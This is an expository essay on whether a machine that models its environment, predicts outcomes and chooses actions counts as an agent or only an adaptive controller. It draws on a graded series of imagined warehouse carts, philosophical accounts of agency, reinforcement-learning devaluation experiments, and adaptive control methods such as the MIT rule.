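# Artificial agency and adaptive control: whether modelling the environment, predicting outcomes and acting on them is enough to make an agent

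## The question and the parts of the loop

Artificial agency is the capacity of a machine to act, if any machine has that capacity. An agent is a system that acts, rather than one in which things merely happen, but philosophers and engineers disagree about what acting requires. Much of the disagreement concerns machines that model their surroundings, predict the effects of their possible actions, and act on those predictions. Some writers hold that such a machine is already an agent. Others consider it only an adaptive controller, a device that keeps a process behaving as wanted and adjusts itself as conditions change, though they differ about what it lacks. The disagreement comes partly from the word "agent" itself. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium that the Canadian AI consortium IVADO held in May 2026, describes a tension between what computer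 scientists mean by the word and what philosophers mean.

### Five versions of a warehouse cart

An imaginary motorised cart carries goods from a loading dock to a packing station. It weighs 100 kg empty and takes loads of up to 200 kg, and nobody enters the weight of the load. Five versions of the cart have the same motor, wheels and battery but differ in their programs and in a few sensors.

The scripted cart follows a fixed list of commands: push with a force of 100 newtons for two seconds, roll for ten, turn left. Ignoring friction, the empty cart reaches 2 metres per second and turns into the correct aisle after 22 metres. The fully loaded cart has three times the mass, so it reaches a third of the speed, turns after only 7.3 metres and hits a shelf. Engineers call following fixed commands in this way open-loop control. University of Illinois lecture slides on cruise control describe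 the same weakness in a car whose throttle setting is calculated in advance, since passengers, hills and wind all make the calculation wrong.

The feedback cart has a speed sensor. Feedback means making the next input depend on the measured result of earlier ones. The program stores a set point, the value that the measured quantity ought to have, which here is 2 metres per second. Many times a second it subtracts the measured speed from the set point to get the error *e*, and it sets the motor force *u* by the rule

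*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t*

The first term applies more force the further the speed is from the set point. On its own it would leave the cart slightly slow, because a cart moving at exactly 2 metres per second has no error and so gets no force to overcome friction. If friction takes 20 newtons and *K*ₚ is 100, the speed settles 0.2 metres per second too low. The second term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing until the error is gone. Caltech's teaching page *Cruise control* applies this rule to a car whose mass varies by a factor of three, and the car reaches the desired speed within about five seconds whatever its mass. A controller can therefore correct for an unknown load without containing any estimate of it.

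However, it corrects errors more slowly when the load is heavy. With *K*ₚ fixed at 100, and ignoring friction and the second term, the error takes one second to fall to 37 percent of its starting value in the empty cart and three seconds in the full one. To correct this, the self-tuning cart's program compares the force the motor applied with the resulting acceleration. If 100 newtons produced half a metre per second squared, the total mass is 200 kg, and the program doubles *K*ₚ to restore the one-second response. This is adaptive control, in which the controller also changes its parameters as it learns how the process responds.

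The route-planning cart stores a map and a rule for calculating how a cart of a given mass moves along each stretch of it. The direct route is 40 metres long and includes a 15-metre ramp, while the other route is flat and 60 metres long. The program predicts that an empty cart will take 20 seconds by the ramp and 30 by the flat route, so it selects the ramp. It predicts that a full cart will slow to half a metre per second on the ramp and take 42.5 seconds in all, so it selects the flat route. As the cart moves, the program checks its predictions against sensor readings. If a pallet blocks the aisle, the program marks the aisle as closed and compares routes again.

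The self-monitoring cart does all this and also keeps a record of its own choices, with the predicted and actual time for each route it selects. If it has underestimated the time for the ramp on eight of the last ten heavy loads, it stops relying on those predictions and asks a person to choose the route. It also monitors its battery and interrupts deliveries to recharge when the charge falls to 20 percent.

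At which of these steps, if any, does the cart become an agent? Each version adds only a sensor or a calculation to the one before. Anyone who thinks the self-monitoring cart is an agent and the scripted cart is not has to either say which addition made the difference or hold that agency is a matter of degree.

### The parts and their names

A controller is a device that sets an input to a process so that the process behaves as wanted. Åström and Murray (2006), in a textbook on feedback, say that a modern controller senses how a system is operating, compares this with the desired behaviour, computes a correction from a model of how the system responds, and applies that correction. They point out that a good thermostat turns the heater off before the room reaches the set point, because heat keeps arriving afterwards. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of the same textbook, lists a common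 third term for the rule above, which predicts future error from the rate at which the error is changing. Ordinary control therefore already involves models and some prediction, so prediction alone does not distinguish the route-planning cart from a thermostat.

The route-planning cart also has a world model, an internal structure from which a system can work out what would follow from an action in a given state. It uses the model for forward search, which means running the model ahead for each option and comparing the predicted results. The executive loop is the whole cycle of sensing, updating the world model, predicting the results of several possible actions, choosing one, acting and checking the result. Engineers use "choosing" for the step that selects an option, but their use of the word doesn't establish whether the cart is an agent.

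A self-model is a system's representation of itself, and the term covers three things. A self-model of position is the cart's place on its own map, which it needs to predict where a left turn leads. A self-model of the body represents properties such as shape and mass. The self-tuning cart has a very small one, its estimate of its total mass. A self-model of decisions and motives represents what the system has chosen and why. Only the self-monitoring cart has anything like this, and its record of past selections falls short of full reflection, which requires representing and assessing one's own motives or decisions and being able to change them as a result. The cart can drop a bad prediction but cannot assess its goal of delivering loads.

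Interoception is the sensing and regulating of the body's internal condition, such as heartbeat, temperature or energy. The battery gauge and its recharging rule look like a crude case of it, though people disagree about how much the likeness matters. In animals, interoception serves homeostasis, which keeps internal variables within the range in which the system can function. Åström and Murray give the example of blood sugar, which is also regulated by feedback. The pancreas releases insulin when the level is high and glucagon when it is low, and together these hormones hold it near 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres.

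The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, outside events. *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) distinguishes this experience from actual control, because the two don't always match. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome, which follows damage to the frontal lobes, make movements towards nearby objects but experience those movements as not their own. Other people feel they have caused events that they did not cause. The feedback cart does control its speed, but that is no reason to think it experiences doing so.

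### Whether it acted, and whether it can act

The question about the carts is whether they can act at all. Hong Yu Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, calls this the "problem of agenthood". He separates it from the "problem of action", which is how to distinguish behaviour that exercises a system's agency from behaviour that merely happens to the system. A hand may rise in greeting, for example, or because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain. Wong argues that the problem of agenthood comes first, since nothing a system does is an action if the system cannot act. Philosophers of action usually discuss the problem of action, and mostly passed over agenthood because they wrote about healthy adult humans, whose status as agents hardly anyone doubts.

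Suppose a forklift bumps the route-planning cart, which rolls two metres, and a minute later the cart's motor drives it two metres further. Anyone can tell these events apart, but the same distinction applies to the scripted cart, or to a washing machine that someone pushes across the floor. Wong's own example is a circuit that gives an output either because it has learned to or because of a glitch. The difference is real, but it leaves open whether the learned output is active in any substantial way.

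Researchers have tried to settle what makes a system an agent in two ways, which Wong calls the architectural and behavioural approaches. The architectural approach resembles physiology in that researchers start with systems that are clearly agents, look for the internal organisation that makes them agents, and ask what carries over to other cases. They disagree widely about what that organisation is. Some require a faculty of reason. The philosopher Tyler Burge requires coordinated behaviour that comes from the central capacities of the whole organism, and finds it even in certain single-celled organisms. Others require the self-maintenance of a living body, or something like it.

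In the behavioural approach, an observer studies what a system does without looking inside it. The observer judges whether the system behaves as if it were acting, or whether making sense of its behaviour requires crediting it with beliefs and desires. Wong includes in this approach Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's, and Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a system by the beliefs and desires one attributes to it.

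Wong argues that architectural tests tend towards chauvinism, since an unfamiliar design may fail for being unlike a human or an animal. Behavioural tests tend towards over-attribution, and Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944 that people will see agents in moving geometric shapes. Wong concludes that a verdict needs both kinds of evidence, and this seems right for the carts. To an observer, the route-planning cart on the flat route looks exactly like a scripted cart whose script contains that route. A pallet in the aisle reveals the difference, because only the route-planning cart turns round. But a cart with a long stored list of detours could also turn round, and someone would have to read its program to distinguish it from the route-planning cart.

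### The textbook's agents and the philosophers'

Wong complains that computer scientists take agenthood for granted. He mainly criticises the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose 2020 edition defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions. Their chapter *Intelligent Agents*, from an earlier edition, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, which includes every cart with a speed sensor. A percept is the input at a given moment, and the "agent function" assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. Another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, defines agents just as broadly and includes worms, thermostats, companies and countries.

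Russell and Norvig sort agents by what happens between percept and action:

- A simple reflex agent applies fixed rules to the current percept alone, as in "if the car in front is braking, brake".
- A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of what its sensors cannot show at the moment. It draws on knowledge of how the world changes by itself and how its own actions change it.
- A goal-based agent represents situations that it is to bring about, and works out what would happen if it did one thing or another.
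- A utility-based agent scores outcomes, so that it can trade speed against safety.

Any of these becomes a learning agent if it gains a part that modifies the rest based on results. The feedback cart is close to a simple reflex agent, though its running sum of past errors gives it a little memory. The self-tuning cart is a modest learning agent, and the route-planning cart is utility-based because it compares travel times. The self-monitoring cart needs no new class, since keeping records about itself is more learning and its battery is one more thing to sense.

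This scheme does not mark a point at which agency begins, and Russell and Norvig do not want it to. They call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. They remark that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone enters 2 + 2, but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. This weakens Wong's complaint somewhat, because a tool of analysis is not meant to solve the problem of agenthood. They also define "autonomy" modestly. A system lacks it to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own percepts, so the self-tuning cart has more of it than the feedback cart. A learning agent's standard of success stays fixed, and they place it outside the agent. This is where the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre objects, in a talk at the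 IVADO symposium that Facal summarises. He argues that agency in the philosophical sense means pursuing one's own ends, whereas AI systems pursue ends that people assign to them.

Philosophers usually tie action to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who held that an action is something intentional under at least one description. If you switch on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still your action, because you meant to switch on the light. On their early view, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, and a reason typically joins a goal to some idea of how to reach it. The standard theory adds that the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, must cause the movement in the right way.

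The route-planning cart has a stored destination and a prediction that the flat route is quicker, which together resemble a goal and an idea of how to reach it. Davidson would not have counted them as a desire and a belief, because he thought such attitudes require language. But his standard is based on adult humans, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, describes a wider range of concepts drawn up by the philosopher Samir Okasha. At the minimal end, it is enough that the motive force comes from inside, so even the scripted cart qualifies because it has a motor and battery. At the maximal end, the activity must express a prior mental intention.

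### Where the views divide

Davoody Beni (2026) argues in *Agency as a functional kind* that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what its actions would lead to. On this kind of view, the route-planning cart is an agent. Opponents answer that it is a larger-scale version of the self-tuning cart, a controller that adjusts a route as well as a parameter. Others require reflection, drawing on Harry Frankfurt's account of persons, who care about which of their own motives move them. For them, the self-monitoring cart is the simplest candidate. Another view requires a bodily sense of being in control, based partly on interoception. According to Facal's summary, Xabier Barandiaran reserves agency for systems that actively maintain themselves and for which some outcomes matter, and he finds this in organisms but not in current AI. Jeff Sebo, at the same symposium, preferred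 to distinguish minimal, intentional and rational agency, and the psychologist Michael Tomasello has likewise described levels of agency in the evolution of animals. All these views are subject to a further dispute about whether the model and the goals are in the cart or only in the description that an observer finds useful.

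## The view that modelling, predicting and choosing is enough

A person deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus checks the weather forecast, works out what would probably happen either way, and takes the option that looks better. Hardly anyone would deny that this person is an agent deciding what to do. The case for the executive loop is that a machine can go through the same steps, and that its behaviour then has the same sort of explanation. The fully loaded route-planning cart turns onto the flat route because its program predicted a slower trip by the ramp. With no load, it would have made a different prediction and a different turn. Anyone who thinks the person acts and the cart does not has to name something else the person has and explain why acting depends on it. The view also avoids the chauvinism that Wong finds in architectural tests, since it concerns how a system is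 organised and leaves open what it is made of.

### Three conditions

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, turn this idea into a set of conditions. They were asking whether a purely quantum system could be an agent, and to answer that they had to say what any agent must be able to do. On their account, an agent must be able to:

- build a world model;
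- use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions;
- reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

They define a world model as an internal representation of the external world that includes the agent's own place in it. Their conditions therefore already require the agent to model its own place, but not its body or motives. A critic who thinks the loop leaves out the self has to say which kind of self-model is missing.

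The agent first represents its situation. It then makes a copy of that representation for each action *A*ᵢ open to it, and in each copy it models itself performing the action. To every outcome *O*ⱼ that might follow, it assigns a probability *p*ⱼⁱ and a utility *U*ⱼⁱ, which is a number for how desirable the outcome is. The expected utility of the action is

*E*ᵢ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼⁱ *U*ⱼⁱ

where the raised *i* labels the action and is not a power. In their example, the chance of rain is 0.8, the exercise from walking is worth 5, and getting wet is worth −10. Walking therefore comes to −5 if it rains and 5 if it stays dry, and its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. If the bus scores higher than −3, the rational choice is the bus. The route-planning cart does a simpler version of this sum, because it treats each prediction as certain and scores a route only by its time.

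Adlam and colleagues call the formula an idealisation. People seldom calculate with numbers, and they sometimes fail to do what is best by their own standards, so the third condition requires the ability to perform the best action reliably but allows for lapses. The process may be deterministic or partly random. Adlam and colleagues also assume that the agent has a fixed set of values and don't ask where those values come from. That question matters a great deal to those who think an agent must have needs of its own.

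A thermostat fails the second condition. It applies a fixed rule to the present temperature and never compares what would happen with the heater on to what would happen with it off. Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that some textbooks count thermostats as agents, and that the biologist Michael Levin has extended the word even to memories, arguing that a traumatic memory can maintain itself in the brain against attempts to suppress it. They set these uses aside, without claiming they are mistaken, because they want to understand the agency people show in everyday deliberation, which many theories of free will also try to explain. The utility-based agent is the closest of Russell and Norvig's classes to what they have in mind, and they illustrate it with a robot taxi that scores routes by time, cost and comfort.

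So excluding thermostats is partly a choice about what to study. Adlam and colleagues offer evidence for this choice, but some of it is weak. They cite Frankfurt as one of the philosophers whose accounts involve weighing alternatives, but Frankfurt requires reflection on one's motives, which their conditions do not. They also cite an experiment by Kulakova and colleagues, in which participants had the strongest sense of agency when they could choose between actions with distinct outcomes. This links deliberation to the experience of control in people, who are already agents, but it doesn't show whether a system without that experience can act.

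The conditions are also merely necessary. A system could meet all three and still lack something else that agency requires, so the fact that the route-planning cart meets them does not prove that it is an agent.

### An essential property

Davoody Beni treats agency as a functional kind, a class whose members, like clocks, have in common what they do rather than what they are made of. He then looks for its "super-explanatory" property, a single property that explains the many others its members share. Gold's atomic number, for example, explains its colour, density and melting point. For agency, he proposes the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, including actions the system never performs, such as the full cart's trip by the ramp.

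Davoody Beni's proposal draws on computational neuroscience, including the free energy principle, which holds that living things limit the mismatch between what they expect to sense and what they sense. Similar descriptions fit many systems that only react to a mismatch after it arises. Fewer systems can model the results of actions they have not yet taken, and this ability does not depend on biology. He framed his definition to cover artificial agents as well as natural ones.

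A claim about essence is easier to refute than a list of necessary conditions because it is open to two kinds of counterexample. The first is a system that models the outcomes of its actions but is clearly not an agent. Opponents can point to model predictive control, a standard engineering method in which a controller searches forward before each adjustment. The second is something that is clearly an agent but lacks such models, and creatures of habit are the obvious candidates.

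### Learning from rewards and searching forward

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Patrick Butlin (2023) assumes that agency takes a range of forms and argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. These learners are programs that try out actions, receive a numerical reward after each, and adjust themselves to collect more reward over time. He also argues that those which use a model of the environment for forward search are capable of what may reasonably be called action for reasons.

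Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, had already proposed conditions for minimal agency. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition of an action as behaviour that a system has learned to produce in a certain internal state, partly because that state correlates with some feature of its surroundings. If a bird's visual system registers red pellets, and the bird learns to peck at them because they taste good, its pecking is an action. Butlin objects that this definition also counts the outputs of AlexNet, an influential program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, as actions. AlexNet learned to output "panda" in response to an internal pattern typical of panda pictures, yet it doesn't pursue any goal. During training it received the correct label after every picture, and its outputs had no effect on which picture came next.

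A reinforcement learner gets no correct answers, and its actions do affect what comes next. To do well, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where rewards are available. Butlin therefore requires that the learning be sensitive to "instrumental value", the contribution an output makes to good results over a whole episode of interaction. In Q-learning, a common method, the learner stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate by some fraction of the error

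*R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

Suppose that turning left at a junction earns 2 at once, while turning right earns nothing but leads to a door, and opening the door earns 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the learner adds the whole error to its estimate each time. The first time it opens the door, the estimate for opening rises to 10. The next time it turns right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so the estimate for turning right rises to 9, above the 2 that turning left earns. From then on the learner turns right because of what that makes possible later, though it stores no information about where turning right leads. For Butlin it is already a minimal agent, but it doesn't meet Adlam and colleagues' second condition,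 because it never works out the consequences of anything.

Butlin is stricter than they are about learning. He denies that a program is an agent if it only plans with a model supplied by its programmer, because it depends too heavily on the programmer's knowledge. This probably excludes the route-planning cart. It estimates its load and records blocked aisles, but it was given its map and its rule of motion, and what it learns from deliveries doesn't change how it selects routes. The self-monitoring cart is a better candidate, since it changes how it selects routes after comparing predicted with actual times. If Butlin is right, the executive loop is enough only when learning has helped to shape it.

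He also denies that prediction without choice is enough. In 2022 he argued that language models trained only to predict the next word were not agents, because their outputs during training did not affect their later inputs, so they could not learn to exploit such effects. He thought a chatbot that predicted a user's replies could take instrumental actions if it could also evaluate where the conversation might go and choose its outputs accordingly. On this view, language models that developers train further by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks could be agents.

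The second step of the argument concerns learners that search forward through possible sequences of actions. Butlin describes one called R-Max, which keeps two tables. One lists the situation expected to follow each action in each situation, and the other lists the reward expected in each situation. The program fills in both from experience. To select an action, it works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, adds up the expected rewards for each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. Q-learning, by contrast, passes information about rewards backwards through past sequences of actions.

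### When the food becomes worthless

The two kinds of learner often behave identically, but they differ when an outcome changes in value. Suppose that pressing a lever delivers food and pulling a chain delivers sugar water. After training, a learner has stored the values 10 for the lever and 6 for the chain. Then the food becomes worthless, for instance because the learner is an animal that has just eaten its fill.

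A learner that has only the stored values compares 10 with 6 and presses the lever. The 10 summarises how well pressing went in the past but doesn't record that food was the reason, so a change in the value of food doesn't alter it. The number falls only when the learner presses the lever again and gets a reward of 0. If each press corrects the stored value by a fifth of the error, the value goes from 10 to 8, then to 6.4, then to 5.12. This is below the chain's 6, so the learner switches to the chain after three presses.

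A learner that searches forward stores a model, which links the lever to food and the chain to sugar water, and separately stores a value for each outcome. When the value of food drops to 0, the learner runs the model for both actions, compares 0 for the lever with 6 for the chain, and pulls the chain at once. It doesn't have to press the lever for worthless food to learn that pressing is no longer worthwhile, though it does need to register that the food has lost its value, and it would have to learn the new connection if someone rewired the lever.

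Psychologists use this difference to find out how animals choose their actions. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe the test in rats that have learned to press a lever for food. If a rat's pressing is goal-directed, it changes when the food loses its value and stops when pressing no longer produces the food. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports an experiment in which mice pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. Before one test, the researchers let each mouse drink its fill of the flavour it had earned by pressing, and before another they gave it a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed much less after filling up on the earned flavour. The lever delivered nothing during either test, so the mice could not have learned from pressing that the drink had become less attractive.

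*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control* explains such results with the same two kinds of computation and suggests that the brain runs both in parallel. One controller underlies habits and stores long-run values, so it does not need to search. The other, which the paper places in the prefrontal cortex, searches a model.

The lever example also shows why forward search might amount to acting for reasons. The forward-searching learner has something like each part of a reason in the standard conception. Its value for sugar water is like a goal, and its stored link between the chain and sugar water is like an idea of how to reach that goal. Together they produce its choice, which could change if either were different. The learner with stored values has nothing that corresponds to the second part. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*,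 quotes Butlin's statement that forward-searching systems represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on those facts. *Discovering Agents* similarly describes agents as systems that would act differently if they knew that the world worked differently.

Dung objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, which is psychologists' term for choosing actions by combining the values of outcomes with information about which actions produce them. Many philosophers require more for acting on reasons, including that the reasons be the agent's own beliefs and desires. Dung points to calculations that the brain may carry out with representations of possible movements. The person doesn't experience these calculations and can't reflect on them, but they would count as intentional action if comparing predicted outcomes were enough for acting on reasons.

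This is a good objection to any view that applies the test to parts of a system. A defender of Butlin can reply that a calculation about arm angles determines only how part of the body moves, while the search in the lever example determines what the whole learner does. Dung's other demand is harder to meet. He suggests that for a belief to be a reason *for* the system, the system may have to be able to represent it as a reason and then endorse or reject it. Forward search doesn't provide this ability, although Dung leaves open whether a system could have reasons of its own in some simpler way.

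### The lookup table

People have long attacked views about inner processes by imagining a machine that behaves identically without them. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a post on an online forum, repeats an example by the AI researcher Rohin Shah. One program plays tic-tac-toe by working out the consequences of each possible move. Another looks up its moves in a giant table that covers every position. They play identically, but only the first seems directed at a goal. If a table could replace this forward search everywhere, calling only one of the machines an agent may seem arbitrary.

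Adlam and colleagues reply that the table is not feasible in complex environments. In the lever example, if food and sugar water can each have any whole-number value from 0 to 10, there are 121 combinations, and a table listing the better action for each would pass the devaluation test. With ten actions leading to ten different outcomes, the table needs about 26 billion entries, while a learner that searches forward needs ten links and ten values. Adlam and colleagues add that a table has no entry for a situation or goal that nobody foresaw. The machine can at best interpolate from nearby entries, which goes wrong when features of the environment interact in unexpected ways.

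These are strong grounds for thinking that a real machine that copes with varied surroundings contains a model, and other researchers have tried to prove that capable agents must contain one. But these grounds concern what someone could build, and a table with 121 entries is easy to build. Adlam and colleagues also argue that any function that reliably selects the best action must already contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each action. That seems too strong for a finished table like this one, which lists actions and contains no predicted outcomes, though whoever compiled it would have needed some.

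A better answer is to accept that the table is possible but deny that it is an agent. The three conditions describe a process, and the table does not carry it out. Adlam and colleagues treat their own quantum circuits the same way. One circuit evaluated a single option and fell back on another by default. Given perfect copies of its input, it did as well as a circuit that evaluated both, but they still called it only a "proto-agent" because it had not deliberated over at least two choices. They concede that in ordinary computers the difference between modelling and matching to past cases is one of degree. They think the difference is sharp in a quantum system, because comparing options requires copies of the same information, and an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly.

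Butlin also thinks that two systems can behave identically but differ in agency, but he attributes the difference to their histories. He considers a program that engineers train to copy everything a reinforcement learner does by giving it the correct answers. He denies that the copy is an agent, because instrumental value affected its learning only through the examples it copied. He thinks a reinforcement learner remains an agent after engineers switch off its learning, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. Two machines could therefore hold the same table of actions and differ in agency because of how each acquired it. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

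Many readers will find that hard to believe, which is a drawback of relying on history. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a forum post by a writer who did doctoral work on reinforcement learning, argues for looking at the present mechanism instead. It recommends the neutral word "policy" for whatever the training produced, and reserving "agentic" for systems that someone has found to plan internally towards a goal they represent. This criterion fits the executive-loop view better than Butlin's test does, because it depends on whether the loop is present rather than on how it arose.

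### Habits and skills

A pianist playing a familiar piece doesn't compare the likely results of different finger movements, and an experienced driver changes gear without considering alternatives. Both are acting, and more skilfully than a beginner who has to think. A view that equates agency with forward search would therefore exclude some of the best examples of action.

Part of the reply is that the conditions apply to agents, not to each thing they do. Adlam and colleagues ask what an agent must be *able* to do, and the pianist can stop and consider whether to leave out a repeat. Search and habit can also work together at different levels of detail. Someone may compare making tea with making coffee, then reach and pour out of habit. The search sets the goal of the habitual actions, and the person can stop them if the milk has run out.

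This doesn't help a system that has only habits, such as the learner at the junction. Adlam and colleagues' conditions exclude it, and it also isn't an agent if Davoody Beni's property is essential. Excluding it may seem too strict when the habits are very good. A commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* points out that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played complex video games without the kind of model that forward search uses, still seem fairly goal-directed, and suggests a smooth spectrum between habit and goal-directed thought.

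Butlin can include these systems because he requires learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, but not a search at the moment of acting. He rejects reasoning in the moment as the test of action because it would group a program that had learned to play Atari games from their scores with AlexNet. Neither reasons much before producing an output, but only the game player's outputs depend on the results of its earlier actions. His view also distinguishes between systems that behave alike. The same commenter mentions a robot that gets through mazes by always following the right-hand wall, and finds it somewhat goal-directed although it has no apparent model. By Butlin's standard, the robot is not an agent if a programmer wrote the rule into it, but it may be a minimal one if it learned to follow the wall because doing so had got it out of earlier mazes.

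## The view that such a loop is only adaptive control

To a control engineer, a machine that changes how it gets through mazes because of how earlier attempts turned out is an adaptive controller. Some autopilots and industrial regulators are adaptive controllers too, and hardly anyone thinks an autopilot becomes an agent when it retunes itself. The deflationary view applies the same judgement to the executive loop. It holds that a machine that models its surroundings, predicts and chooses is doing a more elaborate version of what the autopilot does, so calling it an agent is a mistake or at best a figure of speech. Whether this is right depends on what adaptive control is, and engineers have used the term in both a narrow and a wide sense.

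### An inner loop and an outer loop

The feedback cart has a single loop with fixed gains, the numbers *K*ₚ and *K*ᵢ. An adaptive controller adds an outer loop that measures how well the first is doing and changes its gains. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, find this arrangement in work that Whitaker and colleagues published in 1958, and they think every adaptive method since has used its main idea. The demand for adaptive control came from aviation, because a fast aircraft responds differently to the same movement of its control surfaces at different speeds and altitudes. A controller with fixed gains may therefore work well in only a small part of the range in which the aircraft can fly.

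In model-reference adaptive control, the outer loop's standard is a reference model, an equation that an engineer supplies for how the process should respond to a command. The program runs the equation alongside the real process and adjusts the gains to shrink the difference between the two responses. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, simulate a system like a robot joint that has to follow a moving target angle. At first, friction gives the joint 20 units of damping, and the reference model also specifies 20, so the controller doesn't need to add any. Partway through, the friction falls to a hundredth of what it was, leaving 0.2 units, and the controller has to supply the other 19.8 by pushing against the joint's motion. The outer loop then changes the gains rapidly and the joint keeps following its target, although the program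 receives no signal that the friction has changed.

The reference model describes how the joint ought to move. Despite its name, it is not a world model, because nobody could use it to work out how the real joint would move under a different torque. A model-reference controller therefore adapts without predicting the results of alternatives or choosing between them.

### The MIT rule

Engineers call the earliest rule for the outer loop the MIT rule. It is

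d*θ*/d*t* = −*c* *e* ∂*e*/∂*θ*

where *θ* is the gain that the program adjusts, *e* is the difference between the actual output and the reference model's output, and *c* sets the speed of adjustment. The last factor is the amount by which the error would change if *θ* rose slightly. The rule moves *θ* in whichever direction makes the squared error smaller, a method that mathematicians call gradient descent.

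Take a process that multiplies its input by some number *k*, which is 2, although the program does not have this information. The controller multiplies the command *r* by *θ*, so the output is *kθr*. The wanted output is simply *r*, and *r* is 1, which makes the error 2*θ* − 1. The last factor in the rule is then *k* itself. The program cannot calculate it, but if the engineer at least knows that *k* is positive, a fixed positive number can take its place. Applied in steps, the rule becomes

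*θ* ← *θ* − 0.2*e*

If *θ* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error is 1, so *θ* falls to 0.8. The output is now 1.6 and the error 0.6, so *θ* falls to 0.68. The next step brings it to 0.608. Each step leaves 60 percent of the distance to 0.5, so *θ* approaches that value, at which the output is exactly 1.

In general, each step multiplies the distance from the correct value by 1 − 0.2*k*. If *k* is greater than 10, this factor is below −1, so every correction overshoots and leaves a larger error than before. With *k* = 12, the correct value is 1/12, but *θ* goes from 1 to −1.2, then to 1.88, then to −2.43, and the swings keep growing. A negative *k* also makes the rule diverge, because every correction then moves *θ* away from the correct value.

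Engineers soon found that the MIT rule could make real systems unstable. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that this happened especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement of the error. Engineers then turned to a method named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The designer looks for a quantity that is zero when everything is as it should be and positive otherwise, then chooses an adjustment rule under which that quantity can never rise. In the example, the quantity can be the squared distance of *θ* from its correct value. With *k* = 2 it falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and then 0.03, while with *k* = 12 it rises from 0.84 to 1.65 and then 3.23. In *Regret Analysis*, Gibson and Acharya (2025) use such a quantity to prove that gradient descent stays bounded in a simple estimation problem if the steps shrink when the signals are large.

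Adaptive control has also failed in flight. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 research aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the X-15-3 was the only aircraft in its programme with both advanced pilot displays and an adaptive flight control system. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the start of the accident to an electrical fault in an onboard experiment and lists the adaptive system as a contributing cause, so the crash was not purely a case of an adaptive rule diverging. Gibson and Acharya say that early controllers of this type tuned their gains by heuristics. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the controller's behaviour in a detailed simulation and tested a replacement that they could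 prove was stable.

### Estimating, probing and planning ahead

A self-tuning regulator estimates a model of the process from past inputs and outputs, and computes the gain that would be right if the estimate were correct. In the example above, the first output is 2 when *θ* is 1, so the program calculates that *k* is 2 and immediately sets *θ* to 0.5, though with noisy measurements it would need more data. The self-tuning cart likewise estimates its mass and computes *K*ₚ from that. Engineers call such methods indirect, and call methods like the MIT rule direct because they adjust the gain without estimating the process first.

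The self-tuning cart's estimate of its mass, together with the law that force equals mass times acceleration, is a very small world model, since the two would be enough to work out what any force would do. But the program only puts the estimate into a formula for the gain, and never compares one force with another. Adaptive controllers can also succeed with false estimates. Suppose an output is *a* times one signal plus *b* times another, where *a* is 2 and *b* is 3. If both signals always equal 1, the output is always 5. A program that starts with both estimates at 0 and corrects them equally will stop at 2.5 and 2.5, and its predictions will then be correct until the two signals differ. Gibson and Acharya prove that predictions in this kind of problem converge on the truth, although the estimates need not. For the estimates to converge as well, the signals must vary enough to separate the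 effects of the parameters, a condition called persistent excitation. Vernade and colleagues consider it a notable achievement of adaptive control that many controllers track their targets well without this condition, because they learn only as much as the task requires.

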